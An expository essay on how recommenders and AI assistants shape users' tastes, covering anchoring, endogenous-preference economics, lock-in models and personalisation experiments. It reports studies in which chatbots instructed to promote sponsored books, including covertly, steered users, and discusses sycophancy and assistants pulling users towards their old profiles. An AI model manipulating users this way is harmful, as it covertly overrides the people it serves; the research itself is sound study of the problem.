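Anchoring is the tendency of judgements to stay too close to a number that people have just seen. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested whether a recommender's predicted rating has this effect. In their first experiment, people watched the same sitcom episode and rated it out of five. Before watching, some saw a rating of 1.5 or 4.5, which the researchers had chosen but presented as a recommender's prediction for them. Those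 who saw the high rating gave the episode 3.48 on average, and those who saw the low one gave it 2.78.

In the second experiment, the researchers raised or lowered a real recommender's predictions by 1.5 stars. This three-star difference between the raised and lowered predictions produced a difference of about half a star in people's own ratings, after allowing for the original predictions. In a third experiment, the effect grew in proportion to the size of the change.

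The number had about the same effect when people saw it after the episode, so it probably changed how they rated their enjoyment more than the enjoyment itself. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers described the recommender as an early, tentative version. People seem to have treated the number as evidence about their own taste and to have given it less weight when the source looked unreliable.

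Seeing a low predicted rating for a drama could lead Ruth to rate it lower, even if she enjoys it just as much. The recommender then records that rating as her taste and becomes less likely to recommend another drama. The lower rating also makes the prediction look more accurate than it was.

This bias is difficult to remove afterwards. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that correcting the ratings by algorithm works badly, probably because anchoring differs so much between users and items. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that graphical displays bias people less than numbers do, but none of the displays they tried eliminated the bias. A simpler precaution is to ask Ruth for her rating before showing her the prediction.

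### When the agent can talk

A conversational assistant can vary how it describes each option as well as display a number. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an ebook using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

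| What people used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% |

Listing the promoted books first made no significant difference compared with the search engine, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. The warning and labels didn't significantly reduce the effect. Few people noticed the covert version, and fewer than 10% of identifications of promoted books were correct, counting people who noticed nothing as wrong.

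Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar in place of their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After people learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. The researchers infer that the chatbot had produced real conviction. But most people in every group took the dollar, so few can have cared much about which book they picked. Someone who badly wants a particular book might be harder for an assistant to redirect.

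Assistants can also shift people's priorities without instructions to persuade. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The others read a fixed list of considerations from the same models. On a standard values questionnaire, those who had talked with a model moved towards personal interests and away from social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations relative to the readers. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI. Simon et al. found similarly quick fading, but participants in this study had already written their advice by then, which contained words and ideas from their chats.

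Repeated use may have a more lasting effect. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed people who used an AI daily for a month. The share who said they would choose an AI to talk to about personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. It rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned to discuss personal topics and barely moved among those assigned other topics. The month of use may have changed what people wanted. Some people may also have discovered that they liked confiding in an AI, but that alone doesn't easily explain the shift, because preferences changed even among people who hadn't chosen the support, and the researchers found that it was better only for those who had.

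## Tastes that change through consumption

After a month of daily conversations with an AI, more people said they would choose to confide in one. The economist Alfred Marshall noticed a similar pattern in music: the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Economists still disagree about whether such experience changes a person's taste or makes her better at satisfying a taste she already had. The two accounts can predict the same choices, but they differ on how to judge whether she is better off.

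### Twelve concerts

Suppose an evening of popular music always gives Ruth 5 points of enjoyment. A classical concert gives her 2 + S, where S is the taste she has built up from earlier concerts. S starts at zero, and each concert turns it into 0.8S + 1, so a fifth of the old amount fades and the new concert adds one.

| Concert | S beforehand | Enjoyment | Running total compared with popular music |
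|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| 2nd | 1 | 3 | −5 |
| 3rd | 1.8 | 3.8 | −6.2 |
| 5th | 2.95 | 4.95 | −6.81 |
| 6th | 3.36 | 5.36 | −6.45 |
| 11th | 4.46 | 6.46 | −0.85 |
| 12th | 4.57 | 6.57 | +0.72 |

Ruth's sixth concert is the first she enjoys more than popular music, and by the twelfth she has made up for the enjoyment she lost in the first five. S approaches 5, so later concerts give her almost 7 points each. Over 50 evenings, she gets 75 more points than she would from listening only to popular music.

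An agent that learns from Ruth's first choices will never suggest this. She picks popular music over a concert, and she is right that she would enjoy it more tonight. One trial of the dramas could reveal a taste she already had, but her first two concerts would both seem as bad as she expected. If the agent knew how such tastes usually grow, it could work out from ratings of 2, 3 and 3.8 that her ratings were heading for 7. But real ratings vary from night to night, and one poor performance could hide the trend.

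Occasional concerts might not be enough either. If S also fades by a fifth on evenings without a concert and she goes every other evening, she never gets more than 4.22 points per concert.

She also has to care enough about later evenings for going to concerts to be worthwhile. If the evenings continue indefinitely and she gives each one a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before, that fraction must be above about 0.88.

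### A fixed taste and a growing skill

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, would deny that Ruth's taste has changed. They proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". In their theory, what people want from a concert is the appreciation of music, which they produce for themselves out of time and skill:

U = U(M, Z)

M = M(t, S)

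M is the amount of appreciation, Z is everything else Ruth enjoys, and t is the time she gives to music. S is her consumption capital, the skill in listening she has gained from earlier listening and from education. The function U never changes. An evening of listening produces more appreciation when S is higher, so each unit of appreciation takes her less time. In the example, a unit takes Ruth half an evening at first and about a seventh of an evening in the end. She consumes more of it for the same reason that people buy more of anything that gets cheaper. The early concerts are also an investment, which is why Stigler and Becker expect people to put more time into music when they are young and have many years left to benefit.

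They applied the same reasoning to advertising. In their model, an advertisement changes what people believe a product will do for them, correctly or not, but does not change their tastes.

Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly. They defended it as a way of doing research, because an economist who accepts "tastes changed" as an explanation stops looking for differences in prices and incomes. But nobody observes S directly either, so an economist who can assume whatever growth in skill fits the data has much of the same freedom as one who assumes a change in taste. Stigler and Becker answer that their explanations must still obey the law of demand, which says that people buy less of something as its price rises, whereas a change in taste could go in any direction.

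### Tastes that depend on the past

The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (1971), in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes*, instead let past consumption alter the preferences themselves. Economists call preferences of this kind endogenous, because they depend on something else in the model. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, gives a more general version. A person's utility is U(x; q), where x is the list of goods she consumes now and q sums up what she consumed in the past. Over time,

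dq/dt = Qx − αq

so current consumption feeds into q through the weights in Q, and its influence fades at the rate α. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, extended Stigler and Becker's theory with almost the same equation. Their stock of consumption capital follows dS/dt = c − δS, where c is current consumption and δ is the rate of fading, if the person does nothing else to change the stock.

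The equations match, but Becker and Murphy add up a person's utility over her whole life, while von Weizsäcker does not allow comparisons of utility between different values of q, because each value stands for different preferences. On his view, the 2 points from Ruth's first concert and the 7 from her later ones are on different scales, so the running total in the table is meaningless.

In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) reviewed work from across the social sciences and argued that institutions can also shape preferences. Markets, firms and families affect whom people meet, what tasks they do and what they are rewarded for, and the habits people learn in one setting can carry over to others. In one experiment Bowles describes, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people sets of tasks, and in under four hours the subjects' attitudes had shifted on matters nobody had mentioned, including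 the relation between the individual and society. Bowles concedes that little of the evidence he reviews would convince a determined sceptic.

He also doubts that people choose most of their preferences the way an investor chooses assets. People acquire them through exposure, conformity and activities they began for other reasons. Ruth might come to love concerts because she took a job at a concert hall, without ever deciding to develop a taste for music.

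Bowles offers a test for whether an institution has changed someone's preferences or only her incentives. A changed preference should still affect what she does in new situations after the incentive is gone. However, the test does not distinguish a new taste from a new skill, since Ruth would keep either one in a new situation.

### Why choices fit both accounts

Substituting Stigler and Becker's second equation into their first gives U(M(t, S), Z). This is a ranking of musical evenings and other goods that depends on past listening, which is what von Weizsäcker assumes. Anyone who starts from his account can also relabel the effect of past listening as a skill. Under either description, if Ruth looks only at tonight, she chooses the concert when 2 + S is greater than 5. It is impossible to tell from her choices which description is right, however many are recorded.

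Becker and Murphy offer a test of whether people plan ahead, but it can't show whether their tastes change. Suppose a concert hall announces that prices will go up next year. A person who plans ahead should go to fewer concerts now, because building up S is less useful if she will attend less later. The economist Robert Pollak's models of habit assume a myopic consumer, who doesn't foresee how today's consumption will affect tomorrow's tastes and so wouldn't react until prices rose. An early reaction is therefore evidence of foresight. But a person who foresees that her tastes will change and plans for it, which Albert and Hahnel call purposeful preference molding in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, would also react early.

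Becker and Murphy insist that their theory differs from theories of changing preferences in more than language. But they are mostly contrasting it with theories in which several personalities fight for control of an addict. Their theory differs less from one in which a single person makes consistent plans for her own change of taste.

Other evidence could help show whether Ruth has gained a skill or her taste has changed, though both could easily happen at once. If she has gained a skill, she should notice things in the music that she used to miss, such as a theme that returns in a different key. If she hears no more than before but enjoys it more, her taste has probably changed.

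The difference matters considerably for welfare. If only Ruth's skill has grown, the 75 points are an ordinary return on an investment, and an agent that never suggests concerts fails her by a standard she has held from the start. If her taste has changed, she preferred popular music at the start and prefers concerts at the end, and neither ranking determines how much weight the other should get.

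### Habits that do harm

A growing taste can also leave a person worse off. Suppose an evening with a betting app gives Ruth 6 − 0.5S points and an evening without it gives her 5 − S, where S now measures her past betting. S grows by the same rule as with the concerts and shrinks by a fifth on each evening without betting.

On the first evening, betting gives Ruth 6 points and not betting gives her 5. After many evenings, S is close to 5, so betting gives her only about 3.5 points and not betting gives her about 0. She is worse off than before she started, but her preference for betting has grown from 1 point to about 3.5. An agent that learned from her choices would record an increasingly strong taste for betting and cater to it.

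Giving up betting, like taking up concerts, makes a person worse off at first and better off later. If Ruth stops, she won't feel better than she would have felt betting until the seventh evening, and it will take until the seventeenth to make up for the evenings when she felt worse.

This example has the two features that Becker and Murphy use to describe harmful addiction. Reinforcement means that consuming more now leads a person to consume more later. Tolerance means that the same amount gives her less satisfaction than it used to. In their model, reinforcement occurs when

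(σ + 2δ) × a > b

Here a measures how much past consumption adds to the appeal of consuming now, and b measures how quickly the harm from an extra unit of past consumption rises as the stock builds up. Impatience (σ) and fast fading (δ) make addiction more likely because both make future harm count for less. In the betting example, playing every evening beats never playing only for someone who gives each evening less than about 77% of the weight of the one before. The concerts required a weight of more than 88%. Becker and Murphy similarly describe alcoholics and drug addicts as tending to live for the present, and joggers and religious people as tending to look to the future.

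Strong reinforcement can also create a tipping point, below which consumption falls to zero and above which it rises to a high level and stays there. A brief push can therefore have a lasting effect. Becker and Murphy cite soldiers who became addicted to drugs under the stress of the Vietnam War. Most gave them up after coming home, but many did not. In the concert example, the tipping point is S = 3, and five concerts are enough to take Ruth past it. From then on she would choose concerts herself, even if she considered only that evening each time.

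Becker and Murphy's more controversial claim is that addicts usually plan ahead. As evidence, they point to the Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking. Eleven years later, Americans were smoking 34% fewer cigarettes per head, which is hard to explain if most smokers ignored the future. But they accept that those who kept smoking may have been more short-sighted.

Critics objected that the theory implies addicts are happy, since they are doing what they think best. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier without the drug. This defence holds only if people foresee the effects of their consumption. If Ruth was thinking only of the first evening when she opened the betting app, then by her own judgment she would have been better off never seeing it.

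### Judging by old tastes or new ones

Concerts are a mistake if judged by Ruth's initial tastes, since they give her 2 points and popular music gives 5. An agent that always used this standard would reject every taste that takes time to acquire. Concerts are an improvement if judged by the tastes she ends up with, but the betting app then looks good too, because once Ruth has the habit, she would rather bet than not.

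Pollak, whom Albert and Hahnel quote at length, distinguished conditional from unconditional preferences. A conditional preference takes a person's history as given. With months of betting behind her, Ruth prefers to bet tonight, by 3.5 points to 0. An unconditional preference also compares histories, so it would compare the 3.5 points of a life with the habit with the 5 of a life without it. Judging whether she is better off requires the unconditional kind, which we can't infer from her choices tonight because she can't choose her past. Pollak concluded that economists could say very little about welfare when tastes change. If tastes are malleable enough, he warned, the claim that markets give people what they want may mean only that people "come to want what they get". Albert and Hahnel think he gave up too soon, because tonight's consumption is part of tomorrow's history, and someone who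 understands this does, to some extent, choose between histories.

Von Weizsäcker tried to avoid comparing whole histories. He calls a change an improvement if a person can get there by steps that each look no worse than the recent past by her tastes at that moment, with a definite gain at the end. But someone who tires of whatever she has could feel better off at every step and still finish where she began. Von Weizsäcker rules this out by assuming that preferences are adaptive, meaning that people value what they have more than they would if they were used to something else. With some further assumptions, he proves that everything a person might consume can be ranked consistently, so that she can reach one option from another by improving steps exactly when it ranks higher. This partly answered *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* (Pollak, 1976), which had shown by counterexample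 that such a ranking does not always exist.

Pollak also raised an objection that the later theorem does not remove. A non-smoker who would refuse three packs of cigarettes a day might accept half a pack. Once used to that, she might accept a whole pack, and so on up to three. Each step looks like an improvement when she takes it, so under the rule she is better off at three packs. Pollak thought her willingness to take the small steps showed only that she didn't understand how habits form.

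The rule goes wrong in the opposite direction with the concerts. Ruth's first concert takes her from 5 points to 2, so no improving path starts there. The theorem doesn't cover her case anyway. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people with the same budget end up consuming the same things whatever their initial tastes, but Ruth settles on popular music if S starts at 0 and on concerts if it starts at 5.

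### Standards above both

In work that includes *A Radical Analysis of Welfare Economics and Individual Development* (1972), Herbert Gintis looked for a standard in people's meta-preferences, or what they want their preferences to be. Albert and Hahnel report his example of someone who would like to care more for poetry because it is cheap and those who love it seem to get a great deal from it. A person's complete preference structure combines these meta-preferences with her ordinary wants. By this standard, an agent could suggest concerts to Ruth if she would like to become a concert-goer, and keep the betting app away from her if she would hate to become a gambler.

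Gintis himself saw one weakness, that people can only guess how satisfied they would be with different tastes. Another follows from his argument against conventional economics that nobody can justify an institution by appealing to preferences it helped to form. An agent that shapes what Ruth likes may also shape what she would like to like, and then her approval proves little. Gintis also thought it conceivable that psychological testing might one day identify a person's goals for her own development better than she could. Albert and Hahnel object to this because they fear readers would take it as support for letting experts choose people's preferences, and they hold that people have a right to decide what kind of person to become.

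*A Reformulation of Normative Economics for Models with Endogenous Preferences* supplements the usual measure of welfare with a second ranking based purely on virtue. Changes in Ruth's tastes can't alter that ranking, but someone else has to decide what counts as virtuous.

Bernheim and Rangel propose a more cautious rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The rule never overrules a choice, and it works well where old and new tastes agree. If Ruth always prefers a good seat to a bad one, the agent should get her the good seat. But the rule can't rank concerts against popular music, because she chooses differently before and after her tastes change. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* suggests using meta-preferences to refine rankings of this kind, which brings back the difficulties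 with Gintis's standard.

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people who choose the worldview by which they will judge their experiences. A person considering a new worldview asks what she would do if she held it, and then judges the result by both worldviews:

value = (1 − λ) × (result judged by the new worldview) + λ × (result judged by the present one)

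The weight λ depends on a trait called mindset flexibility. If λ is 1, only Ruth's present tastes count, and if it is 0, only the new ones do. Leaving aside the early concerts, becoming a concert-goer is worth 7(1 − λ) + 2λ to her and not changing is worth 5, so she should change if λ is below 0.4. In a version where worldviews can lie anywhere between two extremes, Bernheim and colleagues prove that the best choice is always one of the extremes, depending on which side of a threshold the person starts.

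This theory describes how people choose, and using it to judge whether they have chosen well raises further problems. The formula adds evaluations made under two worldviews, so it needs the common scale that von Weizsäcker says does not exist. A person's actual λ may also differ from the right one, since people can be too stubborn or too easily led. With a low λ, the formula favours any outlook that makes life seem good, even if it does so only by lowering the person's expectations.

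## Whether preference-learning agents hold their users' tastes in place

Lock-in occurs when an agent's behaviour preserves a preference that would otherwise have changed. Suppose Ruth would have gone to concerts with a friend and come to prefer them, but she now spends those evenings listening to her agent's playlists of popular music. The agent has locked in her taste for popular music. Lock-in is always judged against a baseline of what would otherwise have happened, so a person whose tastes stay the same for years is not necessarily locked in.

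### Three routes to lock-in

An agent can lock in a user's taste because it lacks data. If it never suggests concerts to a user, it gets no evidence about how she responds to them, and she doesn't get the experience that would make her like them. This can happen without the agent persuading her of anything. But the agent has to control a large share of what she tries, since a friend who takes her to a concert can undo the effect.

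Delegation can have a similar effect. An assistant that books tickets or answers messages for Ruth acts on its profile of her, which may be out of date. It might keep buying her thriller tickets, for example, after she has gone off thrillers. Her taste has already changed, so this is not yet lock-in, but it becomes lock-in if her new taste needs experience to keep growing and the thrillers take up the time for it.

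The agent can also influence Ruth directly, by moving her back towards its profile of her. An assistant might describe thrillers more warmly because its notes say she likes them, or remind her that slow films usually bore her. This could hold her taste in place even if she sees every option and books her own tickets. (An agent could also lock in a taste by design, if its objective counted only the preferences she started with.)

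Offering Ruth a wider choice of films would help with missing data but would do little about an assistant that talks her out of watching them. Most formal work on how assistants lock in preferences focuses on this kind of direct influence.

### An assistant that trails its user

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. They focus more on values and social norms than on tastes for films. Suppose Ruth joins a firm where people increasingly value blunt feedback. She gradually becomes blunter, but her assistant, which learned from her old emails, still drafts gentle ones.

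The model represents three things as points in the same space. V is what the user values now, M is the assistant's estimate of V, and E is the set of values that would serve her best in her present surroundings. At each step,

new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

λ is the assistant's learning rate. At λ = 0.1, the assistant closes a tenth of the gap between its estimate and the user's current values at each step. The user learns from her surroundings at the rate w, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its estimate. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in the equations it measures influence. Their full simulation adds a pull towards the user's friends and a small random change at each step.

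Now let E move steadily by v per step. After a while, V and M move at the same speed as E, but each stays some distance behind. For M to move by v, λ(V − M) must equal v, so the assistant trails the user by v/λ. That gap drags the user back by αv/λ at each step. Her own learning has to make up for this drag and also carry her forward by v, so w(E − V) = v + αv/λ. Rearranging gives her lag:

E − V = (α + λ)v / (λw)

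Tomašev and colleagues use λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and a drift of 0.002 per step by default. The table shows the lag for several strengths of pull and what happens if the assistant learns faster.

| Pull (α) | Learning rate (λ) | User's lag behind E | The same lag in steps | Assistant's lag behind the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 120 | 0.02 |
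| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 40 | 0.004 |

Even with no pull from the assistant, the user is 20 steps behind, because people take time to adapt. A pull of 0.1 doubles the lag, and a pull of 0.5 multiplies it by six. Raising the assistant's learning rate to 0.5 brings the lag back down to 0.08 without weakening the pull, because the assistant then pulls her towards much more recent tastes of her own.

The table also separates the effect of delegation from that of influence. When α is zero, an assistant acting on the user's behalf is 0.06 behind her surroundings, compared with 0.04 for the user herself. Delegation therefore adds only 0.02 to the lag, whereas a pull of 0.5 adds 0.20 to her own lag.

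In this model, the assistant delays change but never stops it. The user in the third row moves as fast as everyone else but reaches each point 100 steps later than she would have without the pull. The assistant also only delays change after a sudden shock. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the system always settles again, though slowly if the pull is strong. In one of their simulations, a large shock hits at step 30 of 150, and they describe the strongly influenced group as trapped. By their equations, a single user with α = 0.5 would still have about 37% of the distance left to cover at the end of that run, compared with 6% at α = 0.1, and would keep closing it. Whether a long delay amounts to lock-in depends on how it compares with the length of a job, a friendship or a lifetime.

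In the model, Ruth's friends can't help her catch up if they all face the same changes and have similar assistants, because they are as far behind as she is. Tomašev and colleagues prove that social influence then has no effect on the average person's path.

Surroundings also consist partly of other people. In an extension of the model, institutions follow the population's average values at a rate κ, and everyone's delay slows the institutions too. The speed of change becomes

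v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

If κ equals w, change happens at half its outside speed when there is no pull, and at one-seventh of that outside speed when α is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

### The trust trap

A user might be expected to notice that her assistant is out of date and stop using it. In the model, she judges it only by how far its estimate is from her present values, and the probability that she uses it is

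P = e^(−γd²)

where d is that distance and γ, set to 5, is her sensitivity to it. In the first three rows of the table d is 0.02, so P is 99.8% in all of them. The user who is 120 steps behind the world finds her assistant as good a fit as the user who is 20 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap: the two agree with each other, so she has no reason to leave, even though both are out of date.

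The trap is clearer after a sudden shock, such as a jump of 1.5 in E. With no pull, the user starts adapting at once and the assistant lags behind. By the model's equations, the probability that she uses it falls to about half before it catches up. With a pull of 0.5, that probability never falls below about 94%, because the pull keeps her too close to the assistant for much disagreement to develop.

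Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever a user says, would make the trap worse by hiding the disagreement that remains. In the model, sycophancy multiplies γ by (1 − s), where s ranges from 0 to just under 1. With s = 0.8, the user with no pull would use the assistant at least 87% of the time after the same shock.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that trust leads to more use and more use to more influence, but their equations leave out this part of the trap by holding α constant. A simulated user who stopped using her assistant would still be influenced by it at full strength. Use affects only how well she does, through the tasks she delegates.

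The model also assumes that people use an assistant more when it fits them more closely. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Annotators compared replies from assistants with and without a memory of the user. They preferred the reply with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. The share preferring memory fell to 34.6% when the assistant was told to personalise more aggressively and rose to 43.3% when it was told to be conservative. Memory helped GPT and Claude but not Gemini. If people find heavy personalisation irritating, they may leave the trap for reasons unrelated to whether the profile is current.

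Showing people their profile might help them notice a problem they would otherwise miss because they agree with what they are shown. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, built a political news recommender that displays the topics and political leanings it has inferred from a reader's behaviour and lets the reader adjust them. Compared with a conventional interface, it made readers more aware that they were in a filter bubble, meaning a stream of content that reinforces what they already believe. Its effect on what they read was mixed and depended on their preferences, and some readers may choose to stay in the bubble even after noticing it.

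### What the model takes for granted

Tomašev and colleagues prove that any increase in α leaves both the user and her assistant worse off. This follows almost directly from the setup, in which the assistant can only pull towards M, and M always lags behind V. The proof therefore shows what a backward pull does, but not whether real assistants exert one.

Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that language models can influence people, but it doesn't show that the models pull people towards their past views or tastes. In one experiment, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Both moved people away from their earlier views. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a promotional chatbot steered people towards sponsored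 books, regardless of what they had read before. An assistant may steer its user towards her past tastes, its owner's products or the average opinion in its training data, and only the first of these would hold her tastes in place.

Tomašev and colleagues consider how an assistant could pull users towards values its developer chose. If the assistant's profile combines the user's values with a fixed set of principles, the fixed part draws all users towards the same point. Groups with different values then become more alike, even if they never meet. This kind of homogenisation would change many users' values.

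The model also assumes that the assistant never helps its user learn. Suppose it instead suggests something 0.01 further in the direction Ruth is already moving. With α = 0.1 and the other settings unchanged, the assistant supplies half of her movement at each step, and her lag is 0.02, half of what it would be with no assistant. The same strength of influence can therefore slow a person down or speed her up. But to lead her in this way, the assistant would have to know where she was heading, and a wrong guess would take her somewhere she would not have gone.

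The model also assumes that there is a best set of values, E, for the user to move towards. This is plausible for some norms at work, but there is no correct balance between thrillers and dramas. For tastes, E is easier to interpret as the point that Ruth's life outside the assistant is drawing her towards. Her baseline is then her path when α is zero, and the assistant adds a lag of 0.04 or 0.20. Under this interpretation, the model measures delay without implying that delay is bad. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some changes in society are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that an anchor to older values could then protect people. Similarly, an assistant that remembered Ruth's views from before she opened the betting app might help her.

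Finally, M learns directly from V in the basic model, whereas a real assistant sees only the user's choices, and she can choose only from what she has come across. Another extension comes closer to this problem by having the assistant filter what the user sees, so that a fraction φ of what she learns from is the assistant's own profile of her. Filtering raises the effective pull to α + φw and lowers her learning rate to w(1 − φ). With φ = 0.5 and no direct influence, her lag rises from 0.04 to 0.10. An assistant that controlled half of what Ruth saw would therefore delay her more than one that saw everything she did and pulled at a strength of 0.1.

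Faster learning has drawbacks as a remedy that the equations leave out. If λ is 0.5, a single evening of cartoons with a visiting niece moves Ruth's profile halfway to cartoons. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updating could make an assistant's behaviour swing back and forth. They also suggest weakening the pull whenever the user falls behind her surroundings. If the assistant does this without also learning faster, its profile stays at the old position and draws her back there once the pull returns. Both adjustments require a measure of how far behind she is, which Tomašev and colleagues accept a real assistant would have to estimate from indirect signals.

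### Agents that try to keep up

Developers have started to test whether assistants can follow a preference that changes. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called PAHF, short for Personalized Agents from Human Feedback, that stores short notes about each user, such as a favourite drink. If it gets an ambiguous request and has no relevant note, it asks a question before acting. If the user corrects it afterwards, it rewrites the note.

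The researchers tested the agent on simulated users in two settings. In one, it fetched and put away objects around a home or office for 40 users. In the other, it shopped for 20 users, who would reject a product over a single wrong feature. The agent first learned each user's preferences from scratch. The researchers then replaced those preferences with new ones, let the agent practise again with feedback, and tested it on fresh tasks without feedback. The table shows how often it got those fresh tasks right.

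| What the agent could do | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Keep no memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Ask before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Learn from corrections after acting | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask beforehand did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. It had stopped asking questions and relied on its outdated notes, which left no apparent doubt about what the user wanted. The problem was less severe in the shopping tasks, where this agent did twice as well as the one with no memory, though still worse than the agents that learned from corrections.

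Liang and colleagues also prove a result about this kind of failure. Suppose an agent asks questions only when it is unsure, its notes always seem clear, and the user's preferences switch at most K times over T tasks. Without feedback after acting, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T, because nothing it observes changes when the preference does. With feedback, it makes only about K mistakes if it updates after the first mistake following each switch. The proof does not cover agents that occasionally ask questions even when they are sure, though they would also discover the changes eventually.

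Corrections work well here partly because the simulated users always give them when the agent gets something wrong. A real user often says nothing. If Ruth's agent puts on a thriller when she would now prefer a drama, she may well watch it anyway, and the agent will record another success.

In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly an agent detects a change in a student's preference within one conversation. They trained a tutor with two teaching styles, explaining and asking questions. After each student reply, a small classifier reads the conversation and picks the style for the tutor's next turn. The students were language models with a hidden preference for one style, and in 1,000 dialogues that preference switched without warning.

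The tutor adopted the new style at the first opportunity in 39.8% of the 1,000 dialogues and never adopted it in 33.8%. When it did adapt, it did so an average of 0.65 turns after the first opportunity. It missed the change in 113 of the 500 dialogues where the student began to want questions, and in 225 of the 500 where the student began to want explanations. Some of these failures were almost unavoidable, since lessons lasted at most eight turns and the switch could come at the seventh. But the students were unusually forthcoming and complained when a turn didn't suit them, as when one told the tutor, "ask me a real question instead."

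Slow detection explains only part of the students' dissatisfaction. The share of their replies without an objection fell from 84.9% before the switch to 62.5% at the switch, then rose to 70.7% from the third turn after it onwards. But even when the tutor had advance notice of the switch, the share was lower in those later turns (74.0%) than before the switch (86.4%).

In a small experiment, *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that assistants became worse at recognizing a preference as users moved from stating it outright to hinting at it through their style or their reactions to past experiences. A dedicated memory system reduced this drop compared with ordinary retrieval from the conversation history, but did not remove it. Gradual changes in taste are therefore hard to follow, because people can't tell an assistant about a change they haven't noticed yet.

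These systems show that a well-designed assistant can greatly reduce the problem of acting for users based on an outdated profile, when its users object. The simulated preferences change on schedule whatever the agent does, so the experiments provide no evidence about the agent's influence on preferences. They can't detect an agent that would have kept a real user's preferences from changing.

### Whether recommendations narrow what people consume

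Researchers with access to real platforms have mostly studied whether personalisation reduces the variety of what people consume, rather than whether it holds their tastes in place. Variety can be measured for each person or across a group, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. If four friends each watch a different film, and a recommender then leads all four to watch the same two, each friend goes from one film to two, but the group goes from four to two.

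Experiments from before 2020 disagreed about how recommenders affect the variety of what people consume, both individually and as a group. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) summarises two of them. Lee and Hosanagar found that introducing a recommender reduced variety across the whole group but left the variety of each person's consumption unchanged or slightly higher. Claussen and colleagues found that personalised news narrowed what individuals read, even in parts of the website without personalisation.

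Holtz and colleagues ran an experiment on Spotify with 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, the subscribers all saw a shelf of ten podcasts to try. Some saw podcasts that a neural network had picked using their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

Personalised recommendations increased podcast streams by 28.90%. Among people who listened to at least one podcast, personalisation was associated with 11.51% less variety in the categories each person heard, and it increased the differences between listeners in which categories they heard by 5.96%.

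Holtz and colleagues do not treat the 11.51% drop in individual variety as a causal effect, because personalisation persuaded many more people to try podcasts and so the listeners in the two groups differed. They also estimated the effect on people who would have listened anyway, and it was still negative. However, they measured variety by category tags, and one podcast can have several. Someone who heard a single podcast with four tags would count as having fairly varied habits. They could not tell how much of the drop came from people choosing podcasts with fewer tags.

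Recommenders have changed a lot since 2019, and a much larger recent experiment suggests the opposite. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the original recommender, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during that time. The improvements increased the number of different titles each person played by 1.2% and total plays by 0.62%.

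Viewing also became less concentrated on the biggest hits. Aridor and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of each title's share of all plays, and this sum fell by 1.2%. The gains went mainly to moderately popular titles, with little change for the most obscure half of the catalogue. Their explanation is that a recommender suggests hits when it has too little data to tell who would like other titles. A better recommender needs less data per title, so it can recommend moderately popular titles to the right people, but the least popular titles still generate too little data. Missing data of this kind can cause lock-in, and better software reduced the problem mainly for moderately popular titles.

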